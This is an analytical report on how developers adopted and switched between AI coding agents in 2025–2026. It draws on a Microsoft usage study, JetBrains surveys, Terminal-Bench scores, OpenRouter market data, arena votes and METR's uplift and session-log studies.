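### Who took up an agent at Microsoft

A company's records can show who had access to an agent and decided not to use it, which public code cannot. In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, combined usage logs with personnel records for tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29.

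Selected divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code from late 2025 onward, while Copilot CLI was available more widely, first as a preview and then generally from February 25. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, where it could complete code, answer questions and work as an agent. The study therefore measures what a command-line agent adds for people who already have AI tools.

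To find out who tried an agent, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied only Copilot CLI. They excluded two divisions with broad access to Claude Code, anyone else with a current or past Claude Code license, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January 5. The remaining software engineers all faced roughly the same decision about whether to add Copilot CLI to their existing tools.

Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was the strongest predictor of whether an engineer would try it. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if none had. For example, if 2% of engineers whose colleagues hadn't used it tried it in a given week, about 6% of otherwise similar engineers would when more than a quarter of their colleagues had. The odds were 82% higher if an engineer's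 direct manager used it. Engineers who had often used Copilot in their editor, and those who wrote many pull requests, were also more likely to try it. Seniority made a modest difference, and years at the company made very little.

This pattern shows how use spread, and it could arise without any difference in the agent's quality, since everyone had access to the same agent. People may copy their colleagues or take a manager's use as a hint to use the agent too. But engineers in the same part of a company also work on similar code. If Copilot CLI handled one team's code well, the whole team might adopt it for that reason and appear to be copying each other. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate influence from similarity.

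An engineer counted as retained if she used Copilot CLI on at least five of the 14 days starting with her first use. Engineers who had previously used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the CLI but had 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative. Engineers who had been writing at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had written none. Two weeks is long enough to distinguish regular use from a brief trial, but not to learn how reliable an agent is across many kinds of task.

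Shortly after the study's last day, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licenses and told them to move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis before the announcement because the forced move would have looked like a change in preference. An outsider with only the usage figures for May and June might have concluded that engineers had tried both agents and preferred Copilot CLI.

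### Whether output rose at Microsoft

Adopters may have been more productive from the start, so comparing their output with everyone else's could mislead. A common remedy, difference-in-differences, compares the change in adopters' output with the change in other people's output over the same period. If adopters went from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14 while the others went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 2 pull requests a month. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool.

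Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a more flexible version of this idea. They compared adopters, engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 and had regularly merged pull requests before then, with ten groups of engineers who never used either agent. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data on how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups. They then used the model to predict what the adopters would have merged after January 5 without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

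As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. The adopters were therefore not already pulling ahead in the autumn, so lasting differences in skill or motivation are unlikely to explain the 24%.

The check can't rule out something else that happened to the adopters in January, such as a deadline for a product that many of them worked on. The comparison groups may also be a problem, because they contain only people who had not used either agent by the end of April. An engineer who moved into a planning job in February would have had little reason to try a coding agent and would also have merged less code. Enough engineers like her would make the prediction too low and the estimated gain too high.

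A second analysis compares each engineer's weeks with an agent to the same engineer's weeks without one. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more. But an engineer who spends a week in meetings will write little code and have little use for an agent, so agent use and merged pull requests would be correlated even if the agent did nothing to speed her up. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association.

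The gain seems to have lasted throughout the four-month study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, with overlapping intervals. That makes novelty a less likely explanation, although four months is too short to show what happens when somebody has to maintain the extra code.

Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, even though outside comparisons at the time generally preferred Claude Code for autonomous work. Copilot can also run Anthropic's models, so the gap need not come from the models. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the agents for different kinds of work, or that Microsoft had tailored its own product better to how its engineers work. They also note that Microsoft's ownership of GitHub is a reason for some caution about this result.

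These estimates measure output but not its value. The rise in merged pull requests is good evidence that the agents changed what engineers delivered, and an agent whose patches never worked could hardly have caused it. But a more capable agent would not necessarily produce a larger rise, and the count might even fall if the agent could finish in one pull request what used to take three. The count could also rise because engineers split their work into smaller pieces or took on jobs they had left undone. One engineer described making larger changes "that I never would have taken on in the past". Such jobs may be worth doing, but engineers had presumably put them off because other work mattered more.

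### Before-and-after studies elsewhere

Outside Microsoft, the evidence on whether gains last is less favorable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, identified by their Cursor configuration files. Commits and lines of code rose at first, but according to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, this gain had faded by the second month and was gone by the third. Robbes and colleagues report that the study also found a decline in code quality, with growing complexity and more warnings from static analysis tools, which look for likely faults in code without running it.

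More complex code takes longer to change, so the decline in quality may have offset the early gain in speed. But a Cursor configuration file remains in a project after developers stop using the tool, which could partly explain why the gain faded. Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two other reasons why their result differs: the Microsoft engineers had a newer generation of agents, and use in the open-source projects may have spread from enthusiasts to people who benefited less, lowering each project's average.

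The Cursor study measures output, and its quality figures come closer to measuring value than any count of pull requests does. A rise in new code is weak evidence of capability, because an agent can write many lines of bad code. In METR's first trial, developers appeared to write more code with AI while taking longer to finish their tasks. A really capable agent would more plausibly produce faster development without a growing number of warnings, and the improvement would last long enough for developers to have had to change the agent's earlier work.

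Results vary widely across other before-and-after studies. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite two that found no change in the number of commits, one of 39 developers at a company over two years and one of three software teams. Studies with direct records of who used an AI tool report increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few percent to over 60%. Because the tools, dates and companies differ, this range is weak evidence of which agents are better.

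Agents may also change the kinds of work that developers attempt. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) examines Claude Code and the range of technologies developers can handle. Murphy-Hill and colleagues count it among the studies that found a large early gain that later faded. The languages used in public code may be shifting too. Among projects that adopted agents, Robbes and colleagues found the programming language Rust in 5.3% of older projects and 10.5% of new ones, and Java in 3.1% of older projects and 0.7% of new ones. They suggest that Rust suits agents because its strict automatic checks give them detailed feedback. However, these are different projects, often started by different people, so the figures don't show that any developer took up a new language because of an agent.

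Even if developers did start working in unfamiliar languages, that would not show that agents had become more capable. By the uplift formula, an agent of fixed ability saves more time on tasks that take longer by hand. A Java programmer might need 30 minutes to make a change in Java and three hours for a similar one in Rust. Suppose that instructing the agent and checking its work take 40 minutes in either language. If the agent succeeds half the time, it spares her an average of 15 minutes' work in Java and 90 in Rust, so only in Rust does it save more time than it takes to use. She may also miss faults in Rust code that she would have caught in Java, and the faulty commits would look as successful as sound ones until somebody found the faults.

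## Keeping, switching and leaving: market data set against scores

Repository traces and company logs show how many developers adopted an agent, but seldom why they chose it over a rival. Benchmark scores only loosely predicted which agents developers moved to in 2026. Codex and Claude Code had nearly the same score on Terminal-Bench in the summer, yet more than twice as many developers used Claude Code at work. The previous winter, Codex had scored far higher than Claude Code but had a sixth as many users. Scores and preferences agree better when people compare models without seeing names or prices, so some of the disagreement probably comes from factors other than output quality.

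### Use at work in 2026

JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports a January survey of more than 10,000 professional developers, and JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 between May and July. Between the two surveys, Claude Code rose from 18% of developers to 39%, and Codex from 3% to 16%. Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. Copilot was at 29% in January, the same as a year earlier, and then fell to 21%. Google's Antigravity, a code editor released in November 2025, stayed at 6%.

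Thirty-nine percent of developers used Claude Code, and 31% used it more than any other tool. About a fifth of its users therefore relied more on something else.

Some of Codex's growth came from more developers hearing of it. In January, 27% knew of Codex and 3% used it at work, or one in nine of those who knew of it. By the summer, 65% knew of it and 16% used it at work, or about one in four. If the rate had stayed at one in nine, about 7% would have used it, so awareness accounts for roughly a third of the rise. The rest came from the higher rate of use among people who knew of it. This split is rough, because 3% is a rounded figure and people who hear of a tool late may be less keen on it.

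Falling awareness can't explain the losses, because awareness of Cursor rose from 69% to 75% and of Copilot from 76% to 79% while use of both fell. Awareness of Antigravity rose from 29% to 47%, but it gained no share.

The figures also vary widely between countries. Cursor's steepest fall was in China, from 28% to 16%. Antigravity had 15% of developers in India, and Claude Code had 47% in the United States. Because an agent's benchmark score is the same everywhere, these differences probably reflect local prices, access and competitors, as well as the somewhat different work developers do in each country.

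With samples this large, random error is under one percentage point for the worldwide figures. JetBrains found most of its January respondents through Instagram ads and about 16% through its own research panel, and it weighted the two surveys somewhat differently. Recruitment and weighting could account for a change of two or three points, but not a doubling. JetBrains also sells competing tools, JetBrains AI Assistant and Junie. It left its name and any mention of AI out of the January ads to avoid attracting enthusiasts or skeptics.

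The January figure for Codex predates its desktop app and its promotion inside ChatGPT. At the time, 28% of developers were using the ChatGPT chatbot for coding at work, so OpenAI had many customers it could offer an agent to.

### The same agents on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench suits this comparison because it tests products such as Claude Code and Codex with their own harnesses. The nearest scores for the winter are in Factory's *Terminal Bench* (2025), a list from December. Factory sells a rival agent and put its own product first. The summer scores for Claude Code and Codex come from Terminal-Bench itself, whose staff ran the evaluations. Cursor's summer score comes from a longer version of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

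| Agent | Use at work, January 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Use at work, May–July 2026 | Score on version 2.1, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 18% | 40.1% | 39% | 83.1% |
| Codex | 3% | 60.4% | 16% | 83.4% |
| Cursor | 18% | not listed | 12% | 79.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | not listed | 21% | not listed |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | not listed | 6% | not listed |

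The near-tie between Codex and Claude Code in August 2026 holds up. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, about a quarter of one of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and each had a margin of error of about two points either way. Snorkel AI's version reverses the order, with 83.2% for Codex and 83.8% for Claude Code. The two were also close on the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July, where Codex passed 34.4% and Claude Code 33.8%, so the tie is not just an effect of both agents running out of hard tasks.

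An index from Artificial Analysis also gave Claude Code and Codex equal scores that month. Its *Claude CodeとCursor CLI* gives Claude Code 67 points, and its *CodexとCursor CLI* gives Codex 67. But Codex led by nine points on one component, a set of repository tasks called DeepSWE, and by three on Terminal-Bench, so Claude Code must have scored higher on other parts of the index. Agents with the same total can be good at different things.

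The tie was also short-lived. In early May, Codex with GPT-5.5 led Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 by almost 14 points. Anthropic closed most of the gap with Opus 4.8 at the end of the month and the rest with Claude Fable 5 in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put Codex ahead again in September, at 87.4%. JetBrains was running its summer survey as the May gap was closing, so no single score can be matched to the 39% and the 16%.

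Part of the winter gap may have come from faulty tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 went from 58.0% to 70.1% between the two versions, while Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex went from 73.3% to 79.1%. The gap therefore narrowed from 15 points to 9 with the same models and harnesses. Claude Code's weaker showing around that time may also have come partly from its use of a lesser model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for frequent small steps, as SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, conjectures.

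Still, Claude Code seems unlikely to have been better than Codex at these tasks in the winter, yet it had six times as many users. In the following months, Codex's use grew fivefold, a gain of 13 percentage points, while Claude Code gained 21. Scores could still drive use if developers need time to notice a good agent, but the table supports that explanation only if growth is measured as a ratio rather than as the number of new users.

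Cursor's decline fits its lower score, although how far it trails depends on the test. It was four points behind the leaders on version 2.1, but on version 3.0 it passed only 17.8%, about half their rate. Both Cursor entries used xAI's Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis ran Cursor with GPT-5.5 at medium effort and gave it 46 points. Cursor users can choose other models, so these results don't describe the product as most people use it.

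Copilot has no score in the table, but Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* compares it with Claude Code on a codebase for business software. With Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code solved 67.9% of the tasks and Copilot 65.9%. With Opus 4.6, Copilot led 66.9% to 65.7%. The intervals overlap in both cases. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and the comparison covers only one codebase in an unusual language. Still, the results show no gap in ability that would explain why Copilot lost more than a quarter of its share while Claude Code's doubled.

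### What five tools can prove

Even a complete table would prove little, because five tools can be ranked in only 120 ways. If use and scores were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly or be exact reverses in 2 of those, or 1.7%. Allowing one swap between neighboring tools raises the chance to 8%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The table has only three scores for the summer, and the rankings of three tools would match perfectly by chance one time in six.

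The tools are also in the table because they are popular, and this selection affects how closely scores appear to track use. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists 142 entries for version 2.0 of the benchmark. The top three, NexAU-AHE, LemonHarness and Capy, were slightly ahead of Codex, but none of them appears among the tools in JetBrains' reports. Including every high-scoring agent with hardly any users would make scores look like a worse guide to how widely an agent is used, but a full comparison would also include many weak agents that nobody uses, which would make scores look like a better guide.

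Price, publicity, defaults and the underlying models changed along with the scores, so the table can't isolate the effect of the scores. Still, the agent with the higher score does not always have more users.

### Models on a marketplace

Switching between models can be much easier than switching between products. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one interface and pay by the token. Many use it through open coding agents such as Cline and Roo Code. Their choice of model should depend less on habit and defaults, and more on differences between the models.

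In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily token counts for 249 models from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and looked at what happened when three new models came out. Use of each new model jumped and then leveled off within a few weeks, although some growth continued. So when switching is easy, many developers try a better model quickly.

Users who adopted new models did not necessarily leave the old ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more use than comparable cheap models, but their use didn't fall when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly taking use from others. Fradkin concludes that models differ both in overall quality and in ways that customers value differently. The data can't rule out the alternative that a large new customer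 happened to join OpenRouter around the time a model was released. OpenRouter's total volume also grew about fivefold in those three months, which could hide a good deal of switching.

Developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude scored lower on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark (60.4% without its reasoning mode, compared with 72.9%) and cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that the benchmark missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for only about two weeks when the data ended, and its free version had usage limits, which weakens the comparison as evidence against benchmarks.

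Later data show a similar pattern over a longer period. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's figures with records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The leading model typically kept first place for a few months. The top ten models of late 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year.

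One would expect such rapid turnover if customers follow quality. Scores and use agree at a coarse level, since programming relied on models close to the best available, while translation and role-play mostly ran on weaker ones.

Market data and benchmark scores agree much less among models with similar scores. Demirer and colleagues found that models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same benchmark intelligence, yet consistently had under 30% of the tokens. Either customers were overpaying enormously or the scores left out something they valued, such as reliability on long tasks, speed or a provider they trusted. When Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same model, so that nobody could have been paying extra for a smarter one, a price 10% lower brought in only slightly more than 10% more tokens. Customers evidently don't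 rush to the cheapest seller even when the model is identical, though the sellers may have differed in speed and in how often they went down.

The two studies' findings on multihoming, the use of several models, are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Fradkin found a mix of models in both Cline and Roo Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most firms with several models used one of them over 90% of the time. They take this as a sign of experimentation more than of lasting reliance on several models. An app has many users, so it can show a mix even if each user sticks to one model, as Cline would if half its users used only Claude and half used only Gemini.

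Azure's records could also understate multihoming. Azure did not offer Anthropic's models during the study period, so a firm that ran GPT on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would have appeared to use only GPT.

### Users who stay with a model

A retention curve tracks a cohort, which is a group of people who first used a model in the same period, such as May. The curve starts at 100% and then shows the share of the cohort that used the model one month later, two months later and so on. If 1,000 accounts started in May and 350 of them used the model in October, the May cohort's five-month retention is 35%. Each month's cohort has its own curve.

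*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves from OpenRouter's request records. For some models, early users stayed far longer than later ones, which the paper calls the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. It explains the effect by proposing that some customers have a job that no existing model can do well. The first model that can do it becomes part of their work, and they have little reason to switch again. Later users either already have a model that fits or are just trying things out.

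If this is right, retention could be valuable evidence of when a model first became able to do something. But the claim rests on the gap between the cohorts, which could have other causes. The records contain times, models and token counts but no prompts or answers, so the researchers could see that an account stayed but not what it used the model for.

The two cohorts may contain different kinds of users. Suppose 70% of professional users and 10% of casual ones stay with a model for five months, whenever they start. If professionals are half of the launch cohort, its retention is 40%. If they are a tenth of a later cohort, its retention is 16%. The model suits professionals equally well in both cohorts, so the launch cohort's higher retention doesn't show that its users found a better fit.

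The release of a competing model can have the same effect. If one comes out in August, the May cohort has had three months to build the old model into its work, while the July cohort has had only one. The July cohort will probably lose more people, even if both have the same kinds of users. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare cohorts doing the same work, or find a model whose early users stayed even after a clearly better and equally cheap one appeared.

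A model's curve can also fall for reasons that have little to do with dissatisfaction. Someone who moves from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 has left the model but still uses Anthropic's models. A firm that grows large enough to buy directly from Anthropic disappears from OpenRouter's data even if it uses Claude more than before. A curve can also stay high because an automated program keeps calling a model for months after anyone last thought about the choice. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose staff were among the study's lead contributors, both have a stake in the subject.

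Old models remain in use for a long time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests sent in late 2025 through AI Ping, a service for reaching openly available models. DeepSeek-V3/R1 still had the largest share of requests, 32%, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 were out. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after newer Qwen models appeared.

This may be inertia, but it can also be sensible, because a company that has adjusted its prompts to one version and tested the results would have to repeat that work for the next. Li and colleagues say they would need to follow customers over time to tell how many were slow to move. Their snapshot is also consistent with the turnover Demirer and colleagues found, since new customers can lift a new model into first place while many old customers keep using the models they already have.

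### Votes without names or prices

Market data mix quality with price and brand. Arenas are websites that remove price and brand from the comparison, along with employers' choices and default settings. A visitor enters a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, the best-known arena, to estimate what people value. Caoui extended the logit model described earlier to estimate how much each feature of an answer, such as its tone or the benchmark scores of the model behind it, adds to its chance of winning, and let these weights vary with the request. Caoui then averaged over a realistic mix of requests to get a value for each model, and calculated how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July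 2024.

Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores. The newer models were worth 38% more if users picked the best one for each request, and 54% more if they stayed with one company. Greater intelligence accounted for 71% of the gain for coding requests, compared with 61% for the average user. Most of the rest came from tone, readability and formatting. Users differed mainly in their taste in style.

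So when people can't see names and prices, their choices agree fairly well with benchmark scores, and more so for coding than for most other uses. This is the best support in the market studies for the view that benchmarks measure something people want. But the 71% doesn't test whether the scores reflect real work, because Caoui measures intelligence by benchmark scores, the length of text a model can take in and whether it is a reasoning model. The votes also concern single answers in a chat window, and voters never have to merge the code they choose.

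People who vote on a model's code may not run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they only read it. Its arena runs the code, so a voter who asks for a photo gallery can see and click on two working web pages. It shows both results at the same time because voters might otherwise favor the faster model. From more than 14,000 sessions, Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes in which people had run the code and exchanged at least two messages with the models.

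OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest in the arena, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. Yet Claude's Sonnet models were the favorites in Cline and Roo Code at around the same time. Brand may explain some of the difference, since the arena's blind vote removes brand and price from the comparison. The tasks may also explain some of it, because the arena's users mostly asked for small, self-contained programs such as games and diagrams, whereas Cline and Roo Code let a model work inside an existing project.

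Critics object that arenas reward style. The most recent evidence comes from *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 779 people supplied their own data, compared full analyses by 12 models, and cast 2,038 votes. Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. *DSArena* found that reports with more charts and tables, and reports that took longer to produce, were more likely to win, after adjusting for which models were competing.

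The voters most often gave completeness as their reason. When three language models judged 500 of the same pairs, they put more weight on validation and consistent numbers, and people chose the report with more charts 13% more often than the models did. That preference isn't necessarily shallow, because a chart can make an analysis more useful, but it is easier to see that a report has many charts than to notice that one contradicts the text.

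This gives model developers a way to raise their ratings without improving the work. Sun and colleagues offer their votes as training data for agents, and a model trained on them could learn to add charts whether or not the analysis needs them. The same worry applies to public benchmarks, but they use a fixed standard of correctness, whereas arena ratings depend only on pleasing the voter. Arena results are therefore good evidence of what people like at first sight, and for code they are better when the voter has run it, but they are weak evidence about faults that appear weeks later.

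### Leaving for reasons other than ability

A developer may leave an agent that works well, most obviously because another is cheaper. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Fable 5 while costing about 40% less and using about half as many tokens. The difference was larger in the autumn. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 58.2% of the tasks for about $600, and Claude Code with Fable 5.1 resolved 57.9% for about $6,200. These totals depend on the effort setting, and many developers pay a flat subscription. Still, a developer who paid by the token could have cut her bill by about 90% that autumn by switching from Claude Code to Codex, even if she expected no better work.

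Limits on use can have the same effect under a subscription. Copilot's paid plans include an allowance of premium requests, which the stronger models use up. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) added GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 to its command-line agent, neither of which counts against the allowance. A developer who has nearly used up her allowance may switch to GPT-5 mini until it renews. Her usage record will then show her moving from a stronger model to a weaker one every month, though her opinion of them has not changed.

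Refusals affect some users far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *编程智能体基准测试* notes that, after it had tested one model, safety filters began to block the model's output more often. The published score did not change. The stricter filtering may have made no difference to most developers, but somebody who tests software for security holes could have suddenly found the agent useless. She would be reasonable to leave because the product had really changed, and no benchmark run before the change could have predicted her decision.

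Employers also choose which agent many developers use. In January, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% overall. JetBrains argues that the rise of Claude Code shows product excellence outweighing lock-in, but Copilot's strength in large companies suggests that contracts and lists of approved tools still matter a lot. Employers can also disable particular models in Copilot's settings, so developers with the same subscription may have different choices. An employer can even end thousands of developers' use of an agent with one decision, as Microsoft's cancellation of Claude Code licenses showed.

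Users sometimes stop using a model because its provider withdraws it. Caoui recounts that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the release of GPT-5 because many users still preferred GPT-4o's style, even though GPT-5 was more intelligent. Any count of GPT-4o users taken while it was unavailable would have shown a mass departure that users had not chosen.

Developers may also blame a model for problems with the service that delivers it. Li and colleagues estimated that choosing the best provider for each request would make DeepSeek-V3.2 generate text about 90% faster on average than DeepSeek's own service did. A developer who gave up on the model because it was slow might have been happy with it from another provider.

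### The missing data on churn

Public figures do not show how many people stopped using an agent. In JetBrains' surveys, Cursor's share fell from 18% of developers in January to 12% in the summer. The proportion of January users who stopped could be anywhere from a third, if Cursor gained no new users, to 100%, if all its summer users were new.

The surveys also don't show which tools people switched to. The 6 points that Cursor lost and the 13 that Codex gained may involve entirely different developers. Satisfaction scores are of little help here. Claude Code had the highest score in January, at 91%, but most people who had tried it and given up would not have been among the users rating it.

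Companies that make coding agents can see when a customer cancels, but usually not which rival the customer chose. OpenRouter can see accounts move between models, but only while they stay on OpenRouter. To measure churn between agents, someone would have to ask the same developers every few months which agents they use for which tasks, who pays, what they have stopped using and why. JetBrains is well placed to do this because it already has a research panel, which supplied about 1,600 of its January responses.

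## Gains estimated from session records and developers' own reports

Following the same developers over time would show which agents they keep using, but not how much they gain from them. Some researchers have estimated the gain from the logs that agents save from each session, and others have asked developers directly. Both groups have to decide what counts as a gain, which is difficult because people who have AI shift their working time toward tasks that it makes faster. METR calls this task substitution.

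### Three measures of uplift

In a note on task substitution, METR distinguishes old tasks, which a person would do on a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which the same person does on a typical day with AI available. New tasks include any that the person still does by hand. Uplift on old or new tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it.

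METR gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take her an hour, and she writes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends half the day on each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Her new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a gain of 50%. To calculate the gain in value, METR assumes for illustration that

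value = √(documents × pull requests).

Value then rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The gain in value falls between the other two for a reason. With AI, the engineer could have kept her old mix of work and done a third more of everything, which would have been worth a third more. She chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least as much as that. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new tasks in 8 hours, but she preferred her old tasks. The old tasks must therefore be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new ones, so value has risen by at most 50%. In general,

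uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Economists have used the same argument since the 1920s to work out how much shoppers gain when prices fall and they buy more of whatever became cheaper.

The three measures can be much further apart. Suppose a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, while a document takes 1 hour either way. The engineer goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 and still writes 4 documents. Her gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. She could truthfully report any of these if asked how much more productive AI had made her.

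Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering under two main assumptions. The person must divide her time to produce the most value, and value must scale in proportion to output, so that doubling every output doubles the value. The second assumption fails if there are diminishing returns. If value were the fourth root of the product of documents and pull requests, the engineer would divide her day the same way, but value would rise by only 19%, less than the uplift on old tasks.

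The ordering also holds only if the person knows how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about that. Suppose AI lengthens a pull request from 60 minutes to 75, but the engineer thinks it saves time and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. Her uplift is then 0.89 on old tasks and 0.85 on new ones, which reverses the ordering. METR accepts that mistakes like this, or time spent learning a new tool, could reverse the ordering in practice.

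### Tasks people do only because they are cheap

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from an analogy in Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which says AI is more like an offer of a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota than a discount on every car. People who take the offer are better off, but by less than the difference between the two cars' original prices.

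Cunningham also imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. For someone who never bought gold, the estimated gain is zero if it is based on what they bought before. If they now spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, buying the same goods at the old price would have taken about twice their income, so an estimate based on their new purchases implies that the invention doubled their income. Neither answer is sensible, since they were content with steel before.

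Estimates of uplift can also differ widely when someone uses AI for only five minutes a day. Cunningham describes using ChatGPT for five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is about 2, because his eight-hour day now includes work that would have taken nearly 16 hours without ChatGPT. If he had always spent five minutes a day on such reviews and got much less done, uplift on old tasks would be only 1%. A value formula like the engineer's, with each activity weighted by its share of the day, would give a gain of about 5%.

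Cunningham and Whitfill show that when people do almost none of a task before AI and a lot of it afterward, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Each app would once have taken months, but he hadn't built any, which suggests that they weren't worth months to him. His choices show only that an app was worth less than the time it used to take and at least the time it takes now. That range is too wide to be of much use when the time has fallen from months to minutes.

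Such tasks seem to be common. In a survey of its own employees, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included useful work like scaling up projects, but also exploration and optional tools such as interactive dashboards.

### METR's transcript study

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) introduced the method of estimating time savings from session records. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI had cut the time by about 80%. These figures leave out much of the work that users did after a conversation ended, such as checking the answer.

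METR's note objects to applying an 80% time saving to whole categories of work, as Anthropic did when it extrapolated to the US economy. Claude may translate a paragraph into French five times as fast as a person could, but that doesn't mean a translator could finish a whole workload five times as fast. People bring Claude the translations it is good at, and they may request many that they would never have paid for. If people shift enough toward such tasks within a category, a huge speedup on the observed tasks can produce hardly any gain in value.

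In a later study, METR applied the method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. One model summarized the agent's side of each session but left the code changes intact. A second model, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR told it to count as zero any work that failed, was abandoned, or existed only because of the agent, such as writing the agent's instruction files.

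METR measured the time people spent with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several sessions. This method can overstate the time, because one short message counts as ten minutes, or understate it, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing may not be counted at all.

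The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it. Allowing for day-to-day variation, it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average number of main agents running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
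| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for an hour or more. Taken literally, A's row implies that each active day's work would have taken roughly 130 hours without assistance. Nobody would have done all that work by hand, so the figure is closer to an uplift on new tasks than to an uplift in value. A's largest time saving, a factor of 196, came from a session with only two human messages, in which the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification.

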